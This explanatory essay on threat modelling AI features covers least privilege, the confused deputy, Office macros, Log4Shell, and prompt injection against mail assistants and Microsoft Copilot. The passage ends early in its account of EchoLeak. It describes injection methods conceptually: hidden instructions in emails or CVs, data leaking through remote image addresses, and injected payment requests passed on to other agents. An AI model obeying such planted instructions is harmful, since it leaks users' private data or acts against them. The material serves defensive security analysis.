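# Threat modelling for AI features that are given access and privileges in existing software

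## Why the risk of an AI feature depends on what it can read and do

An AI feature is a function built on a language model and added to software that already has users, data and permissions. Examples include the summary button in a mail program, a browser's assistant panel, and a coding tool that edits files and runs commands. Such a feature usually works with the user's own access. A mail assistant needs to read a user's correspondence to answer questions about it, and needs permission to send mail to reply on the user's behalf.

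Security engineers examine an AI feature with a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and what stops them. Much of that account concerns the surrounding software. The same AI model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another, because the two products let it read and do different things.

### Assets, attackers and privileges

Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI advises teams to start with assets, the things worth protecting, before considering attacks. In a mail program, these include the stored messages, the ability to send in the owner's name, and the accuracy of what the owner reads on the screen. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) adds the model's input to the list, since an attacker who influences the input influences the output. It also grades how much control an attacker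 has. An attacker who controls one component of the input can contribute to the whole without being able to read or rewrite the rest. A stranger who emails someone with a mail assistant has this kind of control.

The threat model in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, assumes that the attacker can influence web pages, documents, code repositories or the results that tools return. The attacker does not need access to the model's internals or an earlier break-in.

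A privilege is anything a program or account is permitted to read, change, send or run. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A stranger's email crosses a trust boundary when it arrives in an inbox. Older mail programs mostly just displayed the text of a message, so it could do little except persuade a human reader. When a model reads the same text, the text can affect what the software does next. Microsoft therefore advises treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

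The principle of least privilege, set out in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), still applies. It states that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

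An AI feature's job is harder to define because the permissions it needs change with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser assistant told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track tasks. The assistant needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it needs nothing else in the user's GitLab session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the assistant no longer needs permission to write. A conventional phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance. A product that fixes an assistant's permissions at installation has to grant enough for the most demanding request it will ever get.

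### The confused deputy

Excess privilege becomes an attack route when an outsider can steer the program that holds it. *The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the systems designer Norm Hardy, gives the standard example, which he called a "nearly true story". It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a system directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's team later had the compiler record statistics on which language features people used in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler special permission to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

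One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing, the operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened it. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its special permission. The compiler had no way to specify which one a particular write should use. One obvious fix was to make the compiler refuse any output file in SYSX, but that would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. Checking for the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let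 a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. With capabilities, the user gives the compiler a token for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it to give, so there is no question of whose authority applies.

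*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems in which several AI agents work together, lists credential theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. In a theft, the attacker copies a credential and uses it from somewhere else. With a confused deputy, the program that is supposed to hold the credential makes the request from its usual machine, so an alarm that looks for unfamiliar devices or locations won't detect it.

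Hardy insisted that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day the compiler received its extra permission. Finding the problem would have meant re-examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Adding an AI feature to a mature product can make correct code wrong in the same way. The code that fetches messages and the code that sends them may both be sound, but programmers wrote both on the assumption that a person decides when to use them.

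### Instructions and data in one stream

Hardy's compiler received its file name through a slot meant for file names, but a language model has no separate slots for different kinds of input. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens so far. The software around the model therefore has to put everything the model needs into that one sequence, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, and whatever an email search or web page has returned. Special markers show where each part begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that only these markers distinguish the parts, since the model processes every part through the same mechanism.

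Developers train models to give some parts of their input more weight than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes the markers as a way to encode privilege, so that text from a web page should carry less authority than text from the user. The training helps, but determined attackers get past it. The same paper cites 2025 work in which human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

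In September 2022, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" for this weakness in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and a visitor who types a fragment of a command gets the database to run it. Programmers fixed the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

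In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the analogy between the two attacks dangerous. Databases treat commands and values differently, so engineers could enforce that separation to prevent SQL injection, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and designing on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

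In direct prompt injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts them in content that the model will read later, so that it acts for the attacker and not the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the second term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could influence the Bing Chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. They also foresaw that attackers could email instructions to people whose mail programs used a model. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the recruiter's system, hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application.

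The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters because an attacker who injects instructions indirectly gets to use someone else's access. A user who injects them directly can usually make the feature do only what it could already do for them, unless it runs on an account with wider access than theirs.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which he defines as tricking a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. He has complained that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

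So the confused deputy describes an AI feature under indirect attack well, with some differences. Hardy's compiler could not distinguish between the two parties it served. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that cause AI agents to leak data, the uncertainty is about what the user intended, because the agent cannot reliably distinguish between a request to fetch a page and instructions in that page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that the agent's decisions are probabilistic, and that the hostile request arrives as a passage in a document or email, whereas the compiler received an explicit call. These differences make Hardy's remedy hard to apply to AI features. A compiler's programmers can attach the right token to each write, but when a model has read forty emails, there is no dependable record of which one prompted its next step.

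### The lethal trifecta

A quick way to recognise privileges that make data theft possible is to check for the three elements named in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outbound channel. Untrusted content is text, images or files that someone other than the user or operator could have created. An outbound channel is any route by which data can leave the system. A feature that combines all three lets an attacker plant an instruction, have the model collect private data, and receive it, a step known as exfiltration.

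A mailbox supplies the first two elements by itself, since it holds private correspondence and anyone with the address can send mail to it. A tool that sends email supplies the third, but so does displaying a remote image, which is easy to overlook. To show the image, the mail program requests it from a web address, and if the model has written private data into that address, the request delivers the data to whoever runs the server. A link works too if the user clicks it. Willison found the same three elements in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, described in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

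Willison reports that vendors have promptly fixed almost all such flaws in their own products, usually by closing the outbound channel. This stops the theft, but the model remains as easy to mislead as before. Users who connect tools from several suppliers can unknowingly recreate the combination, which no single vendor can then fix.

The trifecta covers little besides data theft. The recruiter's software could approve the wrong candidate, and an assistant with permission to delete files could destroy them, even if neither had an outbound channel. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, widens the third element to include making changes as well as sending messages.

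### One summariser under three grants of access

In a hypothetical example, three products use the same email summariser, built on the same model. In each, an attacker has written an email with hidden instructions, and the model acts on them.

| What the summariser can do | How the attacker's text reaches it | What the attacker can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See only text the user pastes in | The user has to paste it | A false or slanted summary of that text |
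| Read the whole mailbox | The attacker sends an email | False summaries of other messages too; theft of mail if the display provides an outbound channel |
| Read the mailbox and send mail | The attacker sends an email | Theft of mail without any flaw in the display; messages in the user's name; spread to the user's contacts |

The first product is much like the translation program in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023), which talked like a pirate after an attack. Willison did not consider this a crisis. A slanted summary can do more harm, for instance by recommending a fraudulent link, but the user has the original text and can check the summary against it. The only private material the product can read is whatever the user pasted.

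With access to the mailbox, the model can read a hostile message without the user selecting it. It can also read years of contracts, medical letters and password resets. People who ask for an inbox summary don't intend to read every message, so they are less likely to notice if the summary omits an invoice. Whether the mail itself can leak depends on the software around the model. If the summary pane loads remote images, "read-only" access is enough for theft. If the pane shows plain text without images or live links, and the feature has no other tool that contacts outside systems, the attacker can still mislead the user but can't collect data automatically.

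If the assistant can send mail, an attacker no longer needs a display that leaks data. The damage can also extend beyond the mailbox, because a forwarded password-reset message may give the attacker access to the user's other accounts. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass an injected instruction on to other people's assistants, as a computer worm spreads between machines.

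David C's general rule is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. He also repeats a suggestion from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing. A stranger may send mail to an inbox but may not read it or send from it. Applied literally, the suggestion would therefore bar a summariser from sending mail or opening the rest of the mailbox while it handles the stranger's message. That would rule out much of what people want from a mail assistant, which is probably why products seldom follow the rule strictly.

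A product can also move from the second grant to the third by accident. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, gives an example. A developer wants to summarise incoming mail and installs a ready-made plugin that can read messages, but the plugin can also send them. A hostile email then causes the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. OWASP suggests choosing a plugin that only reads mail, connecting to the mail service with read-only authorisation, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft. Read-only authorisation looks the most reliable, since the mail service enforces it whatever the plugin contains. An approval step works only as long as the user pays attention, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists users clicking through permission prompts among the standard ways security designs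 fail.

The risk may also extend beyond the summariser's own permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the assistant passes to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller's identity, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email started the chain. A threat model therefore has to include what a feature can get other components to do.

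The choice of model still matters, because a model that resists injection better will fail less often. But the same harms remain possible when it does fail, and large products face enormous numbers of attempts. Microsoft notes that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment.

The limited data on real incidents also supports this. Prompt injection still tops OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded cases as relatively low. That may be partly because quiet leaks are hard to notice. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place in 2025 to third. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company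 Zenity says expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in that claim.

An AI feature can cause harm without an attacker. OWASP counts a model's mistakes among the triggers of excessive agency, alongside injection. Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an assistant connected to a customer database and asked to update one customer's contact details. A careless prompt can lead it to change the wrong record or export more data than intended. If the summariser misreads a thread when it can only see pasted text, the user gets a bad summary, but if it can send mail, a confidential reply may go to the wrong person. Read-only authorisation blocks that message, as it would block one requested by an attacker.

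## Two older features that became attack routes: Office macros and Log4j lookups

Microsoft Office macros and the lookups in Log4j, a logging library for Java programs, both began as conveniences. A macro let a document carry a small program, and a lookup let a short placeholder stand for a value that the library would fetch. Both features worked as designed, but strangers could write the documents and much of the logged text, and the software processed what they wrote with privileges the strangers did not have. Engineers have since removed most of the danger from both features, which makes the two a fair test of the remedies available for AI features.

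### Programs inside documents

A macro is a series of commands that Office runs in one go. IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) gives everyday uses, such as removing text wrap from a whole Excel spreadsheet, unmerging all its cells, or saving a workbook with the time in its name. People write most macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), a full programming language built into Office. Excel also has an older macro language, XL4.

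Word stored macros in the same files as text, so anyone who shared a document also shared its macros. Word also ran a few macros automatically based on their names, such as AutoOpen, which ran as soon as someone opened the file. This had legitimate uses, such as letting an order form set up its own toolbar or fetch the current price list without a clerk having to find and start a macro.

The macro ran inside Word, and Windows let it do whatever the user could do, including reading, changing and deleting files and starting other programs. Windows 95 had no file permissions to separate one user's files from another's, so a macro there could reach the whole disk. Office programs could also operate one another, so a Word macro could open Outlook, read the address book and send mail. Word did not distinguish between a macro its user had written and one that came from a stranger, which made Word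 a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler.

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, appeared in 1995. When someone opened an infected file, its AutoOpen macro copied the virus into Word's global template, a file that Word loads every time it starts. From then on, Word put the virus into each document the person saved with "Save As". Beyond spreading, Concept did little more than display a small box containing the number 1. The macro that could have held destructive code contained only a remark that this was enough to prove the point. Microsoft accidentally shipped copies of the virus on a CD-ROM.

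The Melissa virus, released in March 1999, used more of the privileges available to macros. Its author posted an infected Word document to an online discussion group, claiming that it contained passwords for pornographic websites. When a reader opened the document and let the macro run, the macro used Outlook to mail the document to the first 50 entries in each of the reader's address books, so recipients saw a message from someone they knew. According to the FBI, the flood of mail overloaded servers at more than 300 companies and government agencies.

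Melissa could also leak data. It copied itself into the global template, so documents the victim wrote later also carried it. If a colleague opened one of those documents, Melissa mailed it to the colleague's contacts, whatever it contained.

A threat model could probably have caught most of this when Microsoft first designed automatic macros. The designers would have asked who could write a file that Word would open, and the answer was anyone, even when documents mostly travelled by floppy disk. They would also have asked what access a macro needed. A macro that unmerges cells needs access to the open document, but not to the address book or the rest of the disk, and it doesn't need to send mail. The principle of least privilege would have suggested confining a macro to its own document until the user granted more access, and not automatically running macros in newly received documents.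 Melissa's speed would have been harder to foresee, because it depended on office workers having email and a mail program that other programs could control.

### A prompt that users clicked through

As an early defence, Microsoft had Word 97 warn users when a document contained macros and let them choose whether to enable them. Melissa spread anyway, and once running, it turned the warning off. Later versions of Office disabled macros by default but showed a bar above the document with a button to enable them.

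The button left the decision to the recipient, who had the least information. According to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, attackers typically persuade the recipient that the content is important and that viewing it requires macros. So the attacker's document supplied the reason to click. In Microsoft's 2022 announcement of a stricter default, quoted by the news site Thurrott, Kellie Eickmeyer acknowledged that the bar warned users but still let them enable a malicious macro with one click, and that many did so unknowingly.

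Attackers still commonly used macros to break into systems. According to IT Brew, the security company Expel found that 82% of pre-ransomware incidents in the first quarter of 2022 began with either a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file. The figure doesn't separate the two. Another company, Netskope, reported that malicious Office files made up 31% of the malware downloads it blocked.

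A stronger control already existed, but administrators had to turn it on. In Office 2013, they could block macros from the internet through Group Policy, the Windows system for managing settings across an organisation, and Microsoft had written about the feature in March 2016. Microsoft supports such policies in the enterprise edition of its Microsoft 365 apps but not in the business edition, so many smaller firms depended on Microsoft's default. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* puts the delay before Microsoft changed that default at close to 25 years.

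### The 2022 block

In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block VBA macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that the new warning bar has no button to enable the macros. A user who wants them has to close the document, open the file's properties and tick "Unblock". An attacker can still talk a user into doing this, but the user can no longer enable the macros with a reflexive click on the warning bar.

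Office recognises a file from the internet by its Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads, email attachments and other files from untrusted locations. The program runs through several checks before it blocks anything:

1. If the file is in a folder that the user or organisation has designated as a Trusted Location, Office opens it with macros enabled.
2. If a trusted publisher has digitally signed the macros, Office enables them.
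3. If an administrator has set a policy, Office follows it.
4. If the user enabled macros in the same file before the change, Office continues to allow them.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros.

The exceptions keep old business processes working, but attackers can target each one. Microsoft warns organisations to control who can save files to a Trusted Location. The label also has gaps, because Windows can attach it only on NTFS disks and files synced through OneDrive don't get it. The change applies only to Office on Windows.

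Even this narrow change met resistance. Microsoft began a preview in April 2022, but announced on 7 July that it was rolling the change back "based on feedback". AskWoody's *Dear Microsoft don't give up on this please* reproduces the notice. The rollout resumed on 27 July, reaching organisations on the slowest update schedule in January 2023 and Microsoft Project in August 2024. People build work around a default that has stood for decades, and some of that work breaks when the default changes.

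### What attackers did next

Proofpoint, an email security company, counted attack campaigns that its researchers had analysed by hand and found that the use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. The lasting rollout didn't begin until late July, so some of the fall must reflect attackers preparing for the announced change, along with Microsoft's separate decision to disable XL4 macros. The counts are also sensitive to a few large groups. XL4 use jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware family was unusually busy that month.

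Later data from two companies, each using its own dataset, show more clearly that the method nearly disappeared. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macro campaigns fell by nearly 66% over 2022 and had barely appeared in early 2023. IBM's X-Force security team, which measured spam volume rather than campaigns, found a 93% year-over-year drop in messages carrying documents with malicious VBA macros.

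Attackers moved to other file types. Over the same months to June 2022, Proofpoint found that the number of campaigns using container files and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container, such as a ZIP archive or an ISO disk image, holds other files, and a shortcut is a small file that starts a program when clicked. Campaigns with shortcuts alone rose by 1,675%, which implies a very small starting number. Wixey describes a similar shift that Sophos saw, including to some obscure archive formats, in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*.

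Containers helped attackers partly because Windows applied the Mark of the Web to the downloaded container but not necessarily to the document inside it. A spreadsheet taken out of the container could therefore look like a local file, and Office would offer the old button. Attackers could also put a shortcut or program in the container instead of a document.

None of these figures shows how many people the replacement attacks infected, so they don't establish how much harm the block prevented overall. There is some evidence that it made attackers work harder. Proofpoint describes criminals who had relied on predictable methods trying one technique after another, with no single reliable replacement emerging. Attackers lost an easy, dependable method but kept operating.

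### How a log message became a request

Programs write records of what they are doing to log files, which developers read when something goes wrong. Grobmeier (2025), in *The long history of log4j*, calls this "the art of making sense of a system". Strangers choose much of the text in a log, since a website might record the address of each page request, the visitor's browser type and the username from a failed login.

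Log4j let developers use placeholders in configuration files for values such as the date or a system setting, which the library then fetched through a lookup. By default, it also searched the log messages themselves for placeholders. JFrog's *Log4Shell 0-day vulnerability all you need to know* gives a harmless example, in which a program logs a sentence containing a placeholder for the Java version and Log4j replaces it with the version number. Log4j searched each message after the program had inserted any text from users, so it could not distinguish the developer's placeholders from those in user text.

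In July 2013, Woonsan Ko asked the project in *JNDI Lookup plugin support* to add another kind of lookup. Ko wanted to keep a separate log file for each application on a web server, and proposed finding the right file through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), Java's standard way to find a resource, such as a database connection, by name. The name can refer to a directory server elsewhere on the network, and that server's answer can lead Java to load an object and the code it needs.

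Ko's request concerned lookups in the configuration, which the people running a program write themselves. It didn't mention log messages. But both used the same substitution system, so JNDI became available in messages too. A stranger could then attack a server in four steps, each with a privilege that the software had granted for some ordinary purpose:

| Step | Privilege it used |
| --- | --- |
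| The attacker enters a JNDI placeholder in a field that the application will log, such as a username | Permission to submit a form, which any visitor has |
| Log4j finds the placeholder in the message and starts the lookup | The library's authority to interpret logged text |
| JNDI contacts a server that the attacker runs | The application's outbound network access |
| Java loads and runs code that the server's answer specifies | Everything the application's account may read, change or run |

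Later versions of Java did not load code from a remote directory server by default, but attackers could sometimes get the same result by misusing code already in the application. The network request alone could also leak data, because an attacker could make Log4j insert a secret from the server's settings into the address it contacted, much as an AI feature can leak mail through the address of a remote image.

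Users had complained about Log4j's message search well before anyone reported an attack. One of them filed *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely* on the issue tracker of the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j's volunteer developers. This user had tried to log text from another program that happened to use similar placeholders, and Log4j kept trying to interpret it. The user argued that nobody could know which strings were safe to log, so there should be a switch to disable lookups, and they should probably be off by default.

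The developers added ways to turn off message lookups but left lookups on by default. Version 2.7, in 2016, let administrators turn them off in each output pattern. In *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups*, Kozak asked for a single switch covering the whole program, which the developers added in version 2.10.0 in 2017. Both options helped only people who knew that the feature existed and had a reason to distrust it.

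### Log4Shell and its successive fixes

On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw, known as Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), to Apache. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) gives a detailed account. The Board was a US government panel with members from public agencies and industry, and this was its first inquiry.

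Log4j's volunteers developed their code in public, so the repair was visible before most users could install it. Kozak, in *Message lookups should be disabled by default*, gave reasons for the change other than the flaw. The feature was confusing, it slowed every log call slightly, and searches of GitHub and the programming forum Stack Overflow had found nobody who used it. Apache marked a test version for release on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly obscured picture of a working attack. The Board thought the company might have discovered the flaw by studying the test version, but could not confirm this.

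Apache published version 2.15.0 on 10 December. The US government's vulnerability database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 because an attack was simple and required no account or action by a victim. Within five days of disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second, although some of that traffic came from researchers looking for vulnerable machines.

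Version 2.15.0 turned message lookups off by default and restricted what JNDI could contact. Apache acknowledged that this wasn't enough, because some non-default configurations still let strangers' text reach a lookup. A design note for a later version, in Debian's copy of the source code, explains one such route. An administrator could configure Log4j to add a value, such as the visitor's browser type, to every log line. Log4j fetched the value and then searched it for more placeholders, so a visitor who controlled the value could still start a lookup without putting anything in the message.

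Goers went further in *Remove support for Lookups in messages*, removing the feature from version 2.16.0. That version also disabled JNDI by default, as The Register reported in *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021). Two more fixes followed before the end of the month.

| Log4j version | Date | What changed | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0-beta9 | 2013 | JNDI lookups became available | Any logged text could start one |
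| 2.7 | 2016 | Administrators could turn off message lookups in each output pattern | Message lookups stayed on by default |
| 2.10.0 | 2017 | Administrators could turn them off for the whole program | Message lookups stayed on by default |
| 2.15.0 | 10 December 2021 | Message lookups were off by default, with limits on JNDI | Some configurations still interpreted strangers' text |
| 2.16.0 | December 2021 | Message lookups disappeared, and JNDI was off by default | An attacker could still make some programs stop responding |
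| 2.17.0 | December 2021 | The developers closed that denial-of-service route | Someone able to edit the logging configuration could still run remote code |
| 2.17.1 | December 2021 | The developers closed the configuration route | |

Apache initially suggested the switches from versions 2.7 and 2.10 as a stopgap for people who could not upgrade. It later moved them to a list of "discredited" measures that left some attack routes open, according to a notice quoted in The Mail Archive. A setting that turns off the best-known route into a feature may still leave attackers other ways to reach it.

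Finding the library was often harder than repairing it. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, and Apache had no list of users. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Software bills of materials, which list a product's components, should have helped, but none of the organisations the Board consulted about them had used one to find vulnerable copies. Many defenders resorted to filtering outbound traffic from affected servers, which left the flaw in place but made it harder for those servers to contact the attacker.

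The Board was somewhat surprised to find that attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. It warned that no authoritative source tracks such attacks and that many organisations don't collect information about them. It expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

### What a review in 2013 could have found

The Board concluded that a focused review of Ko's patch when it came in could have caught the flaw, if the reviewer had enough experience with the security implications of JNDI. The volunteers who ran the project in 2013 didn't have the resources for such a review. They accepted the patch on 18 July, one day after the date on Ko's request. Apache's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have found the problem, though an extensive code audit might have. A technology company that gave evidence said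 design reviews, threat models and audits might have prevented events of this kind.

The risk was harder to see when Log4j gained JNDI lookups in 2013 than it is in hindsight, because researchers didn't demonstrate how to run code through them until the Black Hat security conference in 2016. But a reviewer could have built a threat model without knowing the exact attack. The reviewer needed to ask who could write the text that the new lookup would interpret, follow the answer through the code from the configuration file to the log message, and ask what a lookup could reach. Without JNDI, a stranger's placeholder might have been only a nuisance, putting a date or a version number into a log, but JNDI allowed it to make the server contact another machine.

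As with Hardy's compiler, code that was tolerable with few privileges became dangerous when it received another privilege. Reviewing Ko's patch alone might not have been enough, because the patch worked as described and the danger came from an older part of the library that it did not mention. The equivalent for an AI feature would be to review a new tool without checking every place from which the model takes text.

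Apache's current security documentation treats log messages, and the values that programs insert into them, as untrusted, a boundary that was previously missing. Log4j must still accept any text, because if it rejected hostile text, an attacker could stop the program from logging. Its developers therefore have to ensure that Log4j handles any text safely.

The default setting determined how many people the mistake exposed. Kozak's search suggests that almost nobody would have turned message lookups on if they had been off from the beginning. Log4Shell would then have been a problem for only a few unusual installations. An option to turn lookups off could not protect the many organisations that didn't know they were running Log4j.

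### Whether prompt injection can have a similar fix

Office can block macros because it can distinguish a macro from the text around it, and users lose little because most documents are readable without macros. Log4j's developers could remove message lookups because a logger only has to copy text, not act on it. Neither remedy suits a mail assistant, because it has to interpret strangers' messages to summarise them, and it would be of little use if it blocked all mail from the internet.

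The Mark of the Web also depends on Office handling whole files, each with its own origin. Such labels help much less once a model has read several emails together.

SQL injection looks like a closer match, because databases also have to process text from strangers. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2023 about connecting language models to other services, ThreatDown made the comparison in its headline, *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*. The NCSC's David C called the comparison dangerous in December 2025, objecting to the expectation that a similar remedy will be found.

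The remedy for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. According to David C, this enforces a difference between instructions and data that the underlying system already has, as do the fixes for cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's code, and buffer overflows, in which data spills into memory meant for something else.

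A language model has no such difference to enforce. David C lists the main attempts to add one, which include detecting hostile text, marking some passages as data, and training models to prioritise real instructions. These measures can reduce the number of successful attacks, but he considers it very possible that nothing will ever eliminate the attacks the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

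He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Log4Shell gives some support for this, because after defenders set up firewalls to recognise hostile log text, people soon shared disguised variants on social media. Those variants still had to follow Log4j's formal syntax, whereas an instruction to a language model can be any sentence the model can process, in any language.

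One reasonable objection to the NCSC argument is that it concerns the model and not the whole product. Ordinary code around the model could keep instructions and data apart even if the model can't. For example, it might lock the list of permitted actions before the model reads anything from a stranger. David C accepts much of this. He recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, and cites research by Google and ETH Zurich on such designs. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the result a fix. A parameterised query stops the injection and leaves the website working as before. Locking the list of actions can stop a hostile email from making the assistant send mail, but the email can still distort the summary, and the user loses any help that requires an action outside the list.

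His argument is also not a proof. He writes that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix, which allows for a future kind of model that does separate its inputs, but a team releasing a product now has to work with existing models.

Of the older repairs, reducing privileges does carry over to AI products. Turning off JNDI limited what a lookup could do if hostile text reached it, and filtering outbound traffic limited what a compromised server could contact. Neither measure required the software to recognise an attack. Developers can likewise remove a tool from an AI product or close an outbound channel, and these limits apply even if the model fails to recognise hostile text. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not be a good use for a language model.

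David C says people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites but before most of them had protection. A decade of leaks led to better defaults. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies put AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. He advises them to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several attempts to get an injection right, and the failed calls may be the first sign of an attack.

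## Microsoft Copilot: email, files and new ways for data to leave

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, which includes Outlook, Word, Excel and the chat program Teams. Employees ask it to summarise their mail, find a figure in an old report or draft a new one. To do this, it reads a lot of private material, along with whatever outsiders have sent in. Few AI products have as long a public record of attacks and fixes as Copilot. Since January 2025, security researchers have found several ways to make it leak private material, and Microsoft has closed each one after learning of it.

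### How a stranger's email ends up beside internal files

Copilot relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context, the text the model works from when it writes an answer. According to Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, the research group that found the EchoLeak attack, Copilot runs this search through Microsoft Graph, a service that connects a company's Microsoft 365 data. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

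Microsoft says Copilot accesses only data the user may already view, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. If the company has set its permissions correctly, an employee can't use Copilot to read a colleague's private folder. But old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups can give people access to files they would never have found by browsing. Michael Bargury of Zenity says the designers of permission systems assumed that enough friction would deter curious humans, but AI agents don't get frustrated or tired.

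The permission check covers only whether the employee may read a text, regardless of who wrote it. A stranger's email passes because it is in the employee's mailbox, and a salary file passes because the employee works in payroll. Both can then enter the same context, where the model may treat a sentence in the email as an instruction about the file. Bargury (2024) had already shown at the Black Hat security conference that Copilot read incoming messages without distinguishing external senders from internal ones. He said that an attacker needed a way in, a way to control the model, and a way out.

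*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) sets out a threat model in which the attacker has no account at the company and can't type anything into Copilot, but can email an employee. The email is plain text, with no malware for a mail filter to catch. The employee occasionally uses Copilot for normal work. Copilot could not send email on its own at the time, so it seemed to lack an outbound channel, the third part of the lethal trifecta.

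### EchoLeak and the controls it got past

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. Aim withheld the details until Microsoft had dealt with the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and they became public on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything and only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question after the attacker's email arrived.

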